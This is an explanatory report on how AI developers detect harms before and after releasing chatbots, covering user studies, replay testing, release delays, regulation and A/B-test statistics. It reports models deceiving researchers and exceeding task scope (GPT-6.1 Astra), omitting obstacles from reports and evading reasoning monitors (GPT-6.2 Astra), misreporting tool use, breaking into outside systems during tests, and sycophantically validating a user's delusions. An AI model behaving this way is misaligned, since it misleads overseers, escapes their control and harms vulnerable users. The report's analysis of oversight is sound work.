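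Krueger, whose own tests had produced dangerous advice about eating disorders and suicide, was alarmed that people trusted the technology when they were vulnerable. She and some colleagues thought letting Replika use it was risky. Others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

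These accounts are recollections from about five years later, but they support Krueger's view that some of the harm was foreseen. They seriously weaken the idea that OpenAI had to release ChatGPT to learn that people could become dependent on a chatbot or get dangerous answers from it. They don't show that anyone foresaw how many people would be affected, or that anyone expected a chatbot to tell a user, as one told a corporate recruiter in Toronto, that he had invented a formula that would break the internet.

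The Replika episode can also be read as a success for learning from use. OpenAI made an early model available to developers, and a problem appeared two years before ChatGPT was released. But the company did too little with what it learned. In spring 2025 it was not searching conversations for signs of distress and had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of its release process. By contrast, it had arranged in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT every hour, day, week and month.

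OpenAI has since started to look for such problems by searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. It also uses AI models to find points in past conversations where the user's mood gets worse, and to assess whether ChatGPT's behaviour might be the reason. These conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the company's rules for its models. That helps, but if violations are rare, most of the conversations found this way will still contain none. The search could also easily miss sycophancy, because flattery tends to improve people's mood.

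### Recruited participants and volunteers

A developer can learn from use without releasing a model to everyone. In 2024, OpenAI gave outside testers early access to a more humanlike voice feature. The testers thanked the chatbot more often than usual and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. This early access led to OpenAI's study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI's ordinary data were not enough because the company knew little about its users' lives and could not tell them how to use the product. Phang and colleagues also thought users should be told about any experiment on their emotional well-being and choose whether to join.

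The researchers therefore recruited people with their informed consent and an ethics board's approval, and paid them $100 for completing the study. They randomly assigned the participants to nine groups. Three groups used text, three used a neutral voice and three used a more emotionally engaging voice. In each set of three, one group discussed personal topics, one discussed impersonal topics and one could talk about anything. Participants were supposed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They filled in questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

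In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the study but also socialised slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. Heavier users did worse on all four of the study's measures.

Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those using either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those using text, but the advantage shrank with heavier use. However, the engaging voice itself made people talk longer, for 6.16 minutes a day compared with 4.35 for text. Comparing people by time spent therefore loses part of the benefit of random assignment, because those who chat for ten minutes by text may differ from those who chat for ten minutes with the engaging voice.

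Only 981 of the 2,539 recruits completed the study. If people who felt worse were more likely to drop out, the results look too good. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, far less than the many hours in some of the *Times* cases. The study was also too small to detect rare harm. If 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, there is about a 50% chance that nobody in a group of 981 does (0.9993⁹⁸¹ ≈ 0.50).

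When Phang and colleagues ran automated checks on more than 3 million real conversations, they also identified a group worth watching, a small number of users who accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Both papers came out by early April 2025, before OpenAI released the sycophantic update.

Volunteers who try an early version, as in OpenAI's planned "alpha" phase, use it for their own purposes and can report things that no questionnaire covers. They might well have caught the sycophancy in the April 2025 version. People in the A/B test liked that version, but OpenAI's most vocal users complained about it immediately, and vocal users are probably the kind who volunteer. A teenager in crisis is much less likely to sign up, so an alpha phase could go well and still reveal little about the people most at risk.

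### Simulated users

Testers or software can also act as users. OpenAI has developed tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. These tests hurt nobody, and a developer can repeat them with every candidate model. The MIT group tested GPT-5 with conversations that imitated mental health crises and found a significant improvement, but the model still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. However, simulated users show only the kinds of distress that their designers thought of, and developers can't learn from them how a reply affects a real person.

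OpenAI's October 2025 figures give a rough idea of how well artificial tests predict behaviour in real use. The company compared an updated GPT-5 with the August version on large sets of difficult test conversations, and also estimated the change in real traffic. The table shows the fall in the share of replies that broke OpenAI's guidelines. The test column is calculated from the company's scores.

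| Subject of conversation | Fall in tests | Fall in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 94% | about 80% |

The tests correctly predicted an improvement in all three areas but overstated it in two. All these figures depend on OpenAI's own definition of a good reply, and the clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

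### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's replay method gives a new model conversations that people had with an older one, so it doesn't need invented users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared the method's forecasts with those from OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among kinds of forbidden content that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases. The usual test did so in 54%, hardly better than chance.

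Replay did less well against the simple forecast that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average across all 20. Forecasts matter most when the rate of misbehaviour changes substantially, and replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

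Replay's worst prediction was for calculator hacking, a fault in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues think the main reason was that the replay software did not match the real ChatGPT closely enough. They estimate that with a perfect match, the prediction for the worst category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. But an automated search of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

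Replay generates only one new reply, so it cannot show how a user would respond or whether a false belief would grow stronger over the following weeks. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found that this did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, which were of the model's misbehaviour rather than its effect on people. Replay also needs conversations from an earlier release. A company without users could start with WildChat, whose contributors agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to a chatbot. In 64% of comparisons, replaying WildChat conversations correctly predicted which of two models would behave better.

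Some harms are too rare for any of these substitutes to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in psychotic or manic episodes from 0.06% to 0.07% of people, a study would need about a million people in each of two groups. In practice, only a company with a very popular product could run a comparison that large. The company would have to measure users' health as well as how often they come back and, on Phang and colleagues' principle, ask all two million people first.

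## Models held back, and who can require a delay

A developer can delay a model's release if it has not yet learned enough about the model. In the cases below, OpenAI and Anthropic waited because safeguards were missing or a model behaved badly in tests. Neither said it was waiting until it could explain how a model worked. Interpretability tools have produced warnings about models, including Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released anyway.

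### GPT-2 and the Mythos models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. It published only the smallest of four versions at first, fearing that people would use the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI could not rely on filters or monitoring, because it planned to publish the weights. It waited so that outside researchers could study the smaller versions and work on ways to detect machine-written text. It released two larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, nearly nine months after announcing it.

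OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by the time it released the largest GPT-2 model, as it reported in *GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019). Nobody can tell whether the delay prevented misuse or whether there was little to prevent. The last part of the delay probably achieved the least, because two recent graduates had published their own version of the largest model in August. The largest model was also only slightly more convincing to readers than the next largest. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, its texts scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72.

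Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models in 2026 for a more specific reason, which was that they were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had the first of them in February, but until June it gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). It opened access more widely once it had stronger safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Amodei later wrote, in a reply to a critic, that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is his own estimate, but a four-month delay surely reduced the lead somewhat.

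Defenders therefore had about four months with these models before the public did. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. Attackers could then get a similar ability without Anthropic's safeguards, at most about eight months after Anthropic first had it. As with GPT-2, one company's delay protected people only until another developer caught up. How much the delay helped depends on how many flaws the partners fixed in the meantime.

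### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" level

Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) gives the two ways a model can reach the Critical cyber level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human involvement, or it can plan and run a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. At this level, the framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. It also calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

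On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical. Two days later it began giving selected organisations access, with ordinary paying users to follow within days. The delay of about four weeks was followed by a lasting restriction on the model's cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers has full access to these abilities.

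Missing safeguards were again the reason, but this time OpenAI had to guard against the model's own actions as well as malicious users. The attack on Hugging Face had taken place only weeks earlier.

A model rated Critical can still go on the market. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model with the same rating, to subscribers and outside developers, using the protections it had built for Astra. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's example of a use for Terra is entering invoices into accounting software. Because the release condition concerns safeguards, a developer that has built them for one model can reuse them for the next. This saves time but is safe only if the next model does not fail in new ways.

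### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026, did fail in such a way. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks in internal tests. On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding the model back. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

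OpenAI instead released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had found faults in how well the shelved version stayed "within scope and authorization" and in how it reported its work back to the user.

The successor was not clearly better than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. According to its system card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in the sharply critical *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models were roughly level on most tests of whether a model follows its developers' intentions. But the successor was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is close to the second fault. OpenAI did not compare it with the shelved version, so it may still be a large improvement on that one.

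GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is falling behind, since the tests become more misleading as models improve. OpenAI's monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they saw both the reasoning and the actions. But the results that ended the delay are harder to trust than those for the earlier Astra.

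### Company promises

Anthropic sets out its main release conditions in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which dates from 2023 and requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic originally pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on leading models. It promised instead to publish safety plans and regular risk reports.

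Anthropic was already restricting its Mythos models in the month it dropped the pledge, so a company can hold back a model without having promised to. But outsiders can no longer accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule if it doesn't.

In November 2026 Anthropic again put off general access to some frontier models, this time until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse improved, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and was shifting well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that no security incident had forced the decision, and that Anthropic was setting up computing systems that would make its models' weights harder to steal.

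*Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that nobody outside can see the new one or judge when the safety work is finished. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its stock market debut. The article concedes that some delay probably took place, because Anthropic disclosed one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

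### Waiting alone

A company that waits may lose customers to a less careful competitor, and the public may then be no safer. OpenAI makes a similar complaint in *People must remain in control of the future*. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other developers were working to comparable standards.

Whether a company does more harm than good by delaying a release when its rivals don't depends on how many users leave and how much more harmful the rival's model is. For example, a hypothetical company has 100 million users and an update that is not ready. Over the weeks of a delay, the update would cause 10 serious harms per million users, the company's current model would cause 2, and a rival's model would cause 20.

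If the company releases the update, it causes 1,000 harms, compared with 200 if the company waits and every user stays. Each million users who switch to the rival adds 18 harms, so waiting leads to fewer harms unless more than 44% of users leave. If the rival's model is only as harmful as the unready update, waiting leads to fewer harms unless everyone leaves.

Few companies would lose 44% of their users over a six-week delay. But the example leaves out Anthropic's larger worry about who will build the next generation of models. A developer that stopped for a year might have little influence on those models. The argument about competitors is therefore much stronger against a long halt in development than against postponing one release until a filter works.

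### Proposals for joint pacing

In September 2026 Amodei called on companies to slow down together. His plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), starts with embedded evaluators who have employee-like access and can verify companies' claims about their safety practices. AI companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

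Embedded evaluators could answer much of Tech Trenches' objection, because someone outside the company's management would see the training schedule. The agreement between companies is harder to arrange, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes researchers could use an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk. This is a reason to have powerful models to study, but it doesn't require releasing them to the public.

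His second essay also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, Business Today reports. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work. Since Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, outsiders would need access to check that it keeps to the rule.

OpenAI wants to base its proposed capability thresholds partly on perplexity, which is the exponential of the average prediction error that developers minimise in training. An average error of 1.61 gives a perplexity of 5, meaning that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely tokens. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has published its progress on it. Companies could compare models this way if they used the same text and corrected for differences in how their models divide it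 into tokens. But perplexity does not capture what a model can do with tools, or how later training changes its behaviour, so OpenAI would also use other evaluations.

Amodei also hopes that companies will copy one another's good practices, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's own standard far too low (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). If he is right, every company could match it and still not be safe.

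### Harm during testing

Delaying a public release does not protect people from harm a model causes during testing. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of outside organisations, mostly during security tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A misconfigured test had let Meta's model reach the internet. Google's incidents happened in May, but the company disclosed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired.

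Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. If it had repeated all those runs under the same conditions, it could have expected about three more break-ins. Developers often use a delay to run more tests, which would increase this kind of harm unless they first isolated the tests properly.

OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its isolated training environment so that it can find weaknesses first. It also monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools. Rules that apply only at public release come too late for risks that arise during training and internal use. Amodei therefore asked in his second essay for risk assessments to cover models that companies use internally, according to Scripps News.

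### What the law can require

Developers do not need a regulator's permission to release a general-purpose language model in the European Union or the United States. China comes closer to requiring it. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register many chatbots before offering them to the public, although political content has been a major focus of that review.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Who can stop a release |
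|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Document the model and, for the most capable models, test it and reduce serious risks | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Disclose safety procedures and tests, and report serious incidents | These laws rely on disclosure and do not require approval |
| White House accord | Voluntarily adopt internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody, since the accord is not enforceable |
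| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Test for serious risks, publish safety plans and report on new models | A federal judge, at the request of the Department of Commerce |
| US medicines law | Show that a medicine is safe and effective for a stated use | The medicine stays off the market until the regulator approves it |

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can evaluate the model itself and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore force a delay,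 but a developer may release a model without waiting for the Commission's decision. Withdrawing a model also does not remove copies of weights that have already been published.

California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and fines them up to $1 million for a violation, including breaking their own framework. This gives a company's promises some legal force. The company can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pledge. The law also counts loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in during testing that injured nobody would not qualify on that ground.

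New York came closer to setting a condition for release. In 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a text modelled largely on California's law, which has no such ban. New York's act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed a law, SB 315, in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups the three states' laws as transparency laws and argues that the risks are now clear enough to give the government the power to block a model.

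The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, gives nobody the power to require a delay. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditing, but the accord is voluntary. The government can still apply pressure without a statute, as it did when it approved customers for GPT-5.6 one by one in June. Such intervention can be quick, but the company and the public have no published standard for judging it.

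Anthropic's draft federal bill would create a narrow power to block models. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could act only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

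This is much weaker than the aircraft certification system Amodei recommends as an example, under which a new type of airliner cannot carry passengers until the regulator has certified it. His essay also names automated AI research as a fourth risk that could justify blocking a model, but the draft bill does not list it as a ground for doing so. Nor would the bill allow a model to be blocked for encouraging delusions or dependence, however many people it affected.

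Congress is considering other proposals. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but their September draft would also override state laws. The House's FRONTIER Act would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its sponsors first wanted to stop states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. One of them has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Amodei also says in his second essay that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and should not weaken companies' liability for harm.

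Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but the White House remains Republican. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring finds interest in frontier safety in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) suggest in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may move faster.

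### Approval before sale

In 1938, after a poisonous liquid medicine killed more than 100 people, the United States began requiring manufacturers to show that new medicines are safe. It added a requirement to show that they work in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. If the evidence is inconclusive, the medicine stays off the market. Anthropic's draft bill would instead require the government to prove its case, so a model would stay on the market if the evidence were inconclusive.

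Manufacturers do not have to explain how a medicine works. Doctors have used lithium and general anaesthetics for decades without a full explanation of their effects. The comparison with medicines therefore supports requiring trials and independent review before a model is released, but not requiring interpretability.

Requiring approval before release would largely solve the problem of one developer waiting while its competitors launch, since every developer selling in the same market would have to meet the same standard. It would also take the decision away from people who profit from a launch. A reviewer with no stake in the GPT-4o update of April 2025 might have acted on the testers' unease.

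An obvious difficulty is that reviews can be slow, while new models come out quickly. Amodei says medicines typically take seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline, and even for medicines he wants that to change. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At that pace, the developer would have finished two newer versions before a six-month review ended. Meanwhile, users would go without the improvements, including fixes for faults in the version they were using. A regulator would need a faster procedure for urgent fixes.

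Regulators may also lack the knowledge to set good standards. Amodei gave this as a reason for not writing binding rules in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take. He now thinks independent testers can assess models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also wants protection against political favouritism, since a government that can block a model could punish a company it dislikes or help one it prefers.

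A regulator learns less from a trial of a chatbot than from a trial of a medicine. Unlike a pill, a chatbot may behave differently because it is in a trial. A general chatbot also has no fixed purpose, whereas a doctor prescribes a medicine for a known condition. And a chatbot update can reach everyone within days, while a medicine usually reaches patients gradually. Even if a trial of 3,000 people produced no case of a particular harm, the harm could still affect about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's weekly users.

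These objections are weakest for severe risks that testers can measure directly. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, a correction after release may come too late, and waiting a few more months for the model would do most users little harm. Requiring approval before release makes sense for such risks if the regulator can assess both the model and its safeguards.

Faults in how a model behaves toward users call for a different rule. The sycophantic GPT-4o update changed an existing model, so a law that applied only to newly trained models might not have covered it. For such updates, a regulator could require a staged release in which outside researchers see the results before access widens. That would take weeks rather than years, and the developer would have time to halt the release before the update reached everyone.

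## How A/B tests on users work and what they miss

A staged release protects people only if the developer measures the right things while few people have the new version. Developers usually evaluate chatbot updates at this stage with an A/B test. OpenAI ran one before releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, and the result was favourable.

### Comparing two versions

In an A/B test of an update, one group of users gets the new version and another, the control group, keeps the current one. Because software assigns users at random, the groups differ only by chance in everything else, such as age or reasons for using the product. A difference in results that is too large to be chance must therefore come from the new version. If the company only compared the weeks before and after an update, it could not separate the update's effect from that of other changes, such as a school holiday.

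The basic result is the difference between the averages of the two arms. In a test described in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), an AI support agent handled 80.8% of 17,745 customer conversations automatically, compared with 63.3% of 17,552 for an older scripted bot. The difference is 17.5 percentage points. Another random split would have given a slightly different figure, and the standard error (SE) measures how much such figures typically vary:

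SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

where p is the share of automated conversations in an arm and n is the number of conversations. Here it comes to 0.47 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the difference, in this case from 16.6 to 18.4 points. If the company repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.

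This calculation treats every conversation as independent, but one customer can start several, so the experimenters calculated their own intervals by customer. In the chatbot experiment in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), users averaged more than eight sessions each, and counting each session as a separate person would have made the standard error too small by a factor of almost three.

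That experiment measured retention, where effects are usually much smaller. With about 6,700 users in each arm, the new version raised the share of users who came back the next day by 2.15 percentage points (interval roughly 0.5 to 3.8). The p-value was 0.012, so if both versions retained users equally well, a difference at least this large would appear in 1.2% of tests. Experimenters commonly accept p-values below 0.05. Sessions also became 19% shorter, while total active time per user did not change. Perhaps people got what they wanted sooner and came back with new requests, but retention doesn't measure whether they were better off.

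Companies therefore also watch warning metrics, which must not get worse even if the main result improves. In the support test, satisfaction ratings were slightly lower with the new agent, although fewer customers had to contact support again within a day (21.9%, down from 25.6%). A company should decide before the test how large a fall in satisfaction would make it cancel the launch. Otherwise it will be tempted to ignore a small fall next to a gain of 17.5 points.

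An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose users spend an average of 15 minutes a day with a chatbot, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, and a new version makes one user in 1,000 talk for three hours longer a day. The average rises by 0.18 minutes. With 20,000 users in each arm, the standard error of the difference is 0.3 minutes, so the company would probably miss the effect. It would be more likely to notice if it counted the users who talk for more than three hours a day.

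### Looking at the results early

A company has good reason to check a test before it ends, since the new version may be hurting people. But each check is another chance for random variation to look like a real difference. If a team checks a seven-day test once a day and stops the first time the p-value falls below 5%, it has about a 17% chance of declaring a difference between two identical versions. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) attributes the problem to the sample size, which depends on the results instead of being fixed in advance.

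One remedy, commonly used in clinical trials, is to plan in advance when to check the results and apply a stricter significance threshold at every check. With seven equally spaced checks, a threshold of about 1.3% at each keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) explains that a sequential test like this needs both a rule for when to stop and a rule for deciding which version won.

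Another remedy allows a team to look as often as it likes. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) defines a p-value as always valid if

P(p_T ≤ s) ≤ s

for every threshold s and every stopping time T, when there is no real difference. So the chance of stopping with a p-value of 5% or less is at most 5%, however the team decides when to stop. To see how this is possible, imagine starting with £1 and betting on each new user's result, at odds that would be fair if the versions were equally good. If they are, the chance that the money ever reaches £20 is at most one in 20. A team can therefore treat £20 as strong evidence of a difference whenever it appears. Adobe has built a method of this family into its commercial testing platform, according to *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023). The price is that a test usually needs more users to confirm the same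 effect.

Developers can reasonably require less evidence to stop a test for harm than to launch a new version, because a false alarm only delays an update, while a missed harm reaches every user after launch. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe such an arrangement for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. During its A/B tests, software monitors how Ash handles crises and how often other problems occur, and it automatically rolls back a new version if either gets worse.

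### Rare and slow harm

The number of users a test needs depends on how common the harm is and how much the new version changes it. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

users. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The table starts from OpenAI's 0.07% estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania. The last column applies each increase to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

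| Rate with the new version | Users needed in each arm | Additional people affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14% (double) | about 34,000 | 840,000 |
| 0.105% (half as much again) | about 112,000 | 420,000 |
| 0.077% (one tenth more) | about 2.35 million | 84,000 |

Even if 20,000 people try a new version and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be about 1 in 6,700, which would affect about 180,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

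The largest companies do have enough users to detect small effects. Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 400 million daily users, tested a new recommendation system on 5% of its traffic. *SWIM* (2026) reports a relative rise in retention of 0.048%, with an interval from 0.01% to 0.09%. OpenAI could fill both arms of the largest test in the table with about 0.4% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

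But those numbers are enough only if someone measures the harm. An app automatically records whether a user came back, but someone has to search conversations to detect signs of psychosis. If the search finds only half the cases and raises no false alarms, detecting a doubling takes about 67,000 users in each arm instead of 34,000.

The harm must also appear during the test. Tests of Ash last about 48 hours, so they would miss a delusion that takes three weeks to develop. After a full rollout, there is usually no control arm left. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) explains that business platforms often cannot keep some users on an old model, because maintaining it costs money and gives customers inconsistent experiences. At Slingshot AI, the reason was a policy that forbids leaving users on a version the company strongly believes is worse.

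A model's behaviour is much easier to measure than the rare harm it may cause. In one test of Ash, automated graders classified 13.78% of the candidate version's messages as sycophantic, compared with 2.72% in the control arm. A company can detect a difference that large with only about 100 messages from each version, if the messages come from different users and the grader is reliable. OpenAI had no such measurement of sycophancy when it tested the GPT-4o update.

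### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including more recent data and new ways of using feedback and memory. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call" and admitted that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to reveal sycophancy in enough detail.

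The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

According to the *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and put the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores into A/B tests. The standout was a version called HH internally. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with extravagant language.

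The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. Either way, people inside the company had noticed the behaviour, and OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test results than to their concern.

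After the launch, people reported that ChatGPT had praised absurd business ideas. When one user described stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). People probably liked HH in the A/B test but complained after the launch because a compliment can make one answer more appealing than another, and only someone who sees many compliments realises how little they mean. People in a small test also have few others to compare conversations with, whereas after the launch they could share screenshots.

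OpenAI said the restored March version, known as GG, gave "more balanced" responses, which was presumably true compared with HH. But the *Times* counts GG among the updates that Altman called too sycophantic. GG became the default again, and GPT-4o kept that role until GPT-5 replaced it in August, more than three months later. Some people became strongly attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, Fortune (2026) reported.

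An A/B test compares a new version only with the current one. If the current version already flatters people, a slightly more flattering one will look like a small change, even if both are far from what the company intended. Measuring each version against a fixed standard for acceptable flattery would avoid this problem.

### Selection for retention

A company that keeps whichever version brings more users back may gradually make its chatbot worse for them without meaning to. An update to a language model changes many behaviours at once. Some changes raise retention by making the model more helpful, but others may raise it by making the model agree with everything, end each answer with another question, hide its uncertainty or encourage people to treat it as a friend. Both kinds of change improve the version's result in the A/B test.

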